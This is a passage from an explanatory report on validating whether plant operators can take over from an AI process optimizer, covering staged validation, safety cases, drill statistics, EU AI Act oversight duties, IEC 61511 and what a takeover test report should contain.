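The organizers of the 2015 workshop asked participants whether inferential statistics, the methods for generalizing from a sample, were meaningful for control rooms. Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden project argued that comparing scores with pass marks is only a necessary first step. Evaluators then have to weigh many detailed results together, much as a court weighs evidence, and he knew of no formula for doing so. Scott Malcolm of the reactor designer Candu Energy stressed that a validation has to end in a clear decision that the design is acceptable or not. The two positions are compatible, because evaluators can weigh results without a formula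 and still reach a clear decision.

Boring and Lau point out that evaluators rarely choose crews and scenarios at random, although the usual statistical methods assume they do. Simulator studies also typically need more than ten data points per condition to detect a medium-sized effect. Boring and Lau still consider some statistical principles essential, including the distinction between accepting a bad design and rejecting a good one.

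A plant that wants to state a failure rate from takeover drills needs random sampling and a confidence bound, because a failure rate is a statistical quantity. A claim about every state inside a boundary depends mainly on engineering reasons for thinking that no untested state is worse than those tested. Statistics on how well crews performed at the tested points cannot supply those reasons.

### Validation in several stages

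Many participants at the 2015 workshop saw promise in spreading validation over the development of a control room. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) defines this approach as a series of validation activities, each with its own objectives, methods and results. Under this definition, each activity provides information about whether the system can do its job in its intended environment, and the activities are grouped into stages so that evaluators can meaningfully combine or compare their results.

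Électricité de France had already worked this way on the control room of a new reactor. Cecilia De la Garza's workshop paper lists three preliminary campaigns between 2002 and 2008 and four final ones between 2009 and 2013. Crews worked through simulations of three to four hours, then had debriefings of two to three hours. Early tests let designers correct faults while changes were still cheap. Pedro Trueba Alonso of Tecnatom, a Spanish engineering company, warns that problems found at the very end can be very hard to solve.

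A plant could test takeovers in similar stages. Operators might first review a few plant states chosen by the optimizer on paper, next try the handover display on a simplified simulator, and then do unannounced drills on the full simulator. After the optimizer goes into service, real takeovers would provide further evidence.

But the plant could not add the results together. The Nuclear Energy Agency's task group proposed combining data across stages in an early draft. Outside experts questioned whether this was technically sound, and the group decided to combine each stage's conclusions instead. Likewise, if five crews pass an announced drill with an early version of the optimizer and seven pass a surprise drill with a later one, the results should not be counted as a single test of 12 crews.

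Some of the experts also worried that if validation continued after a control room went into service, nobody could say when the room had been validated. The task group still kept that stage in its example. A plant whose optimizer changes every few weeks has even more reason to keep testing, but it still needs to decide what evidence it needs before letting the optimizer start.

### Drills as part of a safety case

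A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Boring and Lau describe its three elements as requirements, evidence and an argument that connects them. UK defence and nuclear regulators rely on safety cases. American nuclear regulation does not require them, but Boring and Lau suggest using them to combine different kinds of evidence about a control room. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* (2017) argues that a series of evaluations during design provides more complete evidence of safety than a single final test.

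For a distillation column, the requirement might be that operators can reach a controlled shutdown from any state in which the optimizer is allowed to run. The argument could have four steps:

- Separate software keeps the optimizer inside the boundary. Engineers support this with tests that try to push the optimizer outside it.
- Every state inside the boundary leaves at least 20 minutes. The evidence is a large set of simulator runs, checked against step tests and past upsets.
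- Crews need less than 20 minutes. This is where drills come in, together with the engineers' reasons for expecting no harder state between the tested ones.
- If a crew fails anyway, the safety system trips the column before anyone is hurt. Inspection and test records support this.

If the drill results are too favourable, the plant may trip more often, but people are still protected as long as the safety system works and its limits suit the states the optimizer chooses. Without an effective trip, people's safety would depend on the operators taking over successfully, and drills with a dozen crews provide far too little evidence that they would.

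Unlike the other evidence, the drills test the people, the screens and the plant model together. A calculation can show that a crew has 20 minutes, but it is unlikely to show that nobody finds the right trend display in that time, that the procedure relies on a valve the optimizer has already closed, or that two operators each think the other is watching the level. At Halden, analysts who knew the scenarios in detail still misjudged how crews would recover after missing a deadline.

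But drills are few and staged. Operators on a simulator expect trouble. They also know that someone is watching them and face no real conflict between safety and production, as O'Hara and colleagues note. A crew might therefore shut down a simulated column at once but hesitate in the plant because a shutdown would lose a day's output. The results also apply only to the version of the optimizer, the screens and the crews that were tested.

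A safety case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft and its 14 occupants, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was already safe. An independent reviewer should therefore look for a plant state in which the argument fails, because one crew's failure at an untested point would be more informative than ten more successes at the corners of the envelope.

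### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Software that sets valves is easy to halt, but the plant may be unsafe when the software stops. A takeover drill would test whether operators can handle that situation, although Article 14 does not require such drills or treat passing one as proof of compliance.

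Many process plants may fall outside this requirement. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in critical digital infrastructure. Chemical production is not on the list, though AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. An optimizer that only saves steam, while a separate system protects the plant, may not be a safety component. However, the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property. If crews could not cope in drills after the optimizer stopped, it would be harder to argue that the optimizer falls outside that definition.

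The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for the automatic safety systems of process plants. Engineers who apply it estimate how much each independent layer of protection reduces a risk. They can count an operator's response to an alarm as one layer, but they usually credit it with reducing the risk by no more than a factor of ten, meaning they assume the operator fails to prevent the accident at least one time in ten. The operator needs a clear alarm, a defined action and enough time, and the alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. If the optimizer and the alarm use the same level transmitter, one fault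 could give the optimizer a false reading and keep the alarm from sounding.

Drills could inform such an estimate without replacing the risk analysis. To show from drills alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that crews fail no more than 10 per cent of the time, a plant would need to test 29 crews and see no failures. Fewer crews are needed to cast doubt on the credit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, fewer than one in 200 tests of 12 crews would produce five or more failures.

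### A defensible test report

A test report needs to state the claim, the scope of the test, every failure, the margins and the conditions under which the results expire, so that a reader who was not there can judge how far the results apply. The table shows possible entries for a retest of the invented column, after the plant has stopped the optimizer from lowering the sump level below 35 per cent.

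| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Crews reached a controlled shutdown after an unannounced takeover at a sump level of 35 per cent |
| Scope | One state; lost connection to the optimizer; no other fault; 12 crews, each tested once |
| Failures | None; upper bound on the failure rate 22 per cent |
| Margins | The slowest crew took 17 of the 25 minutes available; 3 minutes would remain if the sump drained at the fastest plausible rate |
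| Expiry | Any change to the level limit, handover, alarms or shutdown procedure; otherwise after one year |

The claim describes what happened at one level and does not extend to every state above 35 per cent. A report that makes the larger claim should give the reasons for thinking that no higher level is harder, so that a reviewer can challenge them separately from the drill results.

The report should include failures that the testers blamed on the simulator or an instructor's mistake, and give the testers' reasons. O'Hara and colleagues observe that people tend to recheck unfavourable results more carefully than favourable ones, and they recommend that someone independent verify the analysis. They also ask evaluators to rank deficiencies by their effect on safety and document whether each needs a design change. A minor problem with a known cause may need only a limited retest after the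 change. If the problem is serious or nobody understands its cause, the evaluators should repeat the validation.

For margins, the report should list every crew's time and the time available under each plausible version of the simulator.

Expiry conditions have to fit the claim being certified. A failure rate depends on how often the optimizer visits each state, so retraining the optimizer can make the rate out of date even if the optimizer's limits stay the same. Results from a particular state can stay valid longer if the screens, procedures and handover do not change. But a new version of the optimizer might reach the same sump level with the sump emptying twice as fast, so the boundary has to limit rates of change as well as levels. Crews also change, and operators who stay get out of practice at manual control, so a plant should set an expiry date even if it never changes the software.
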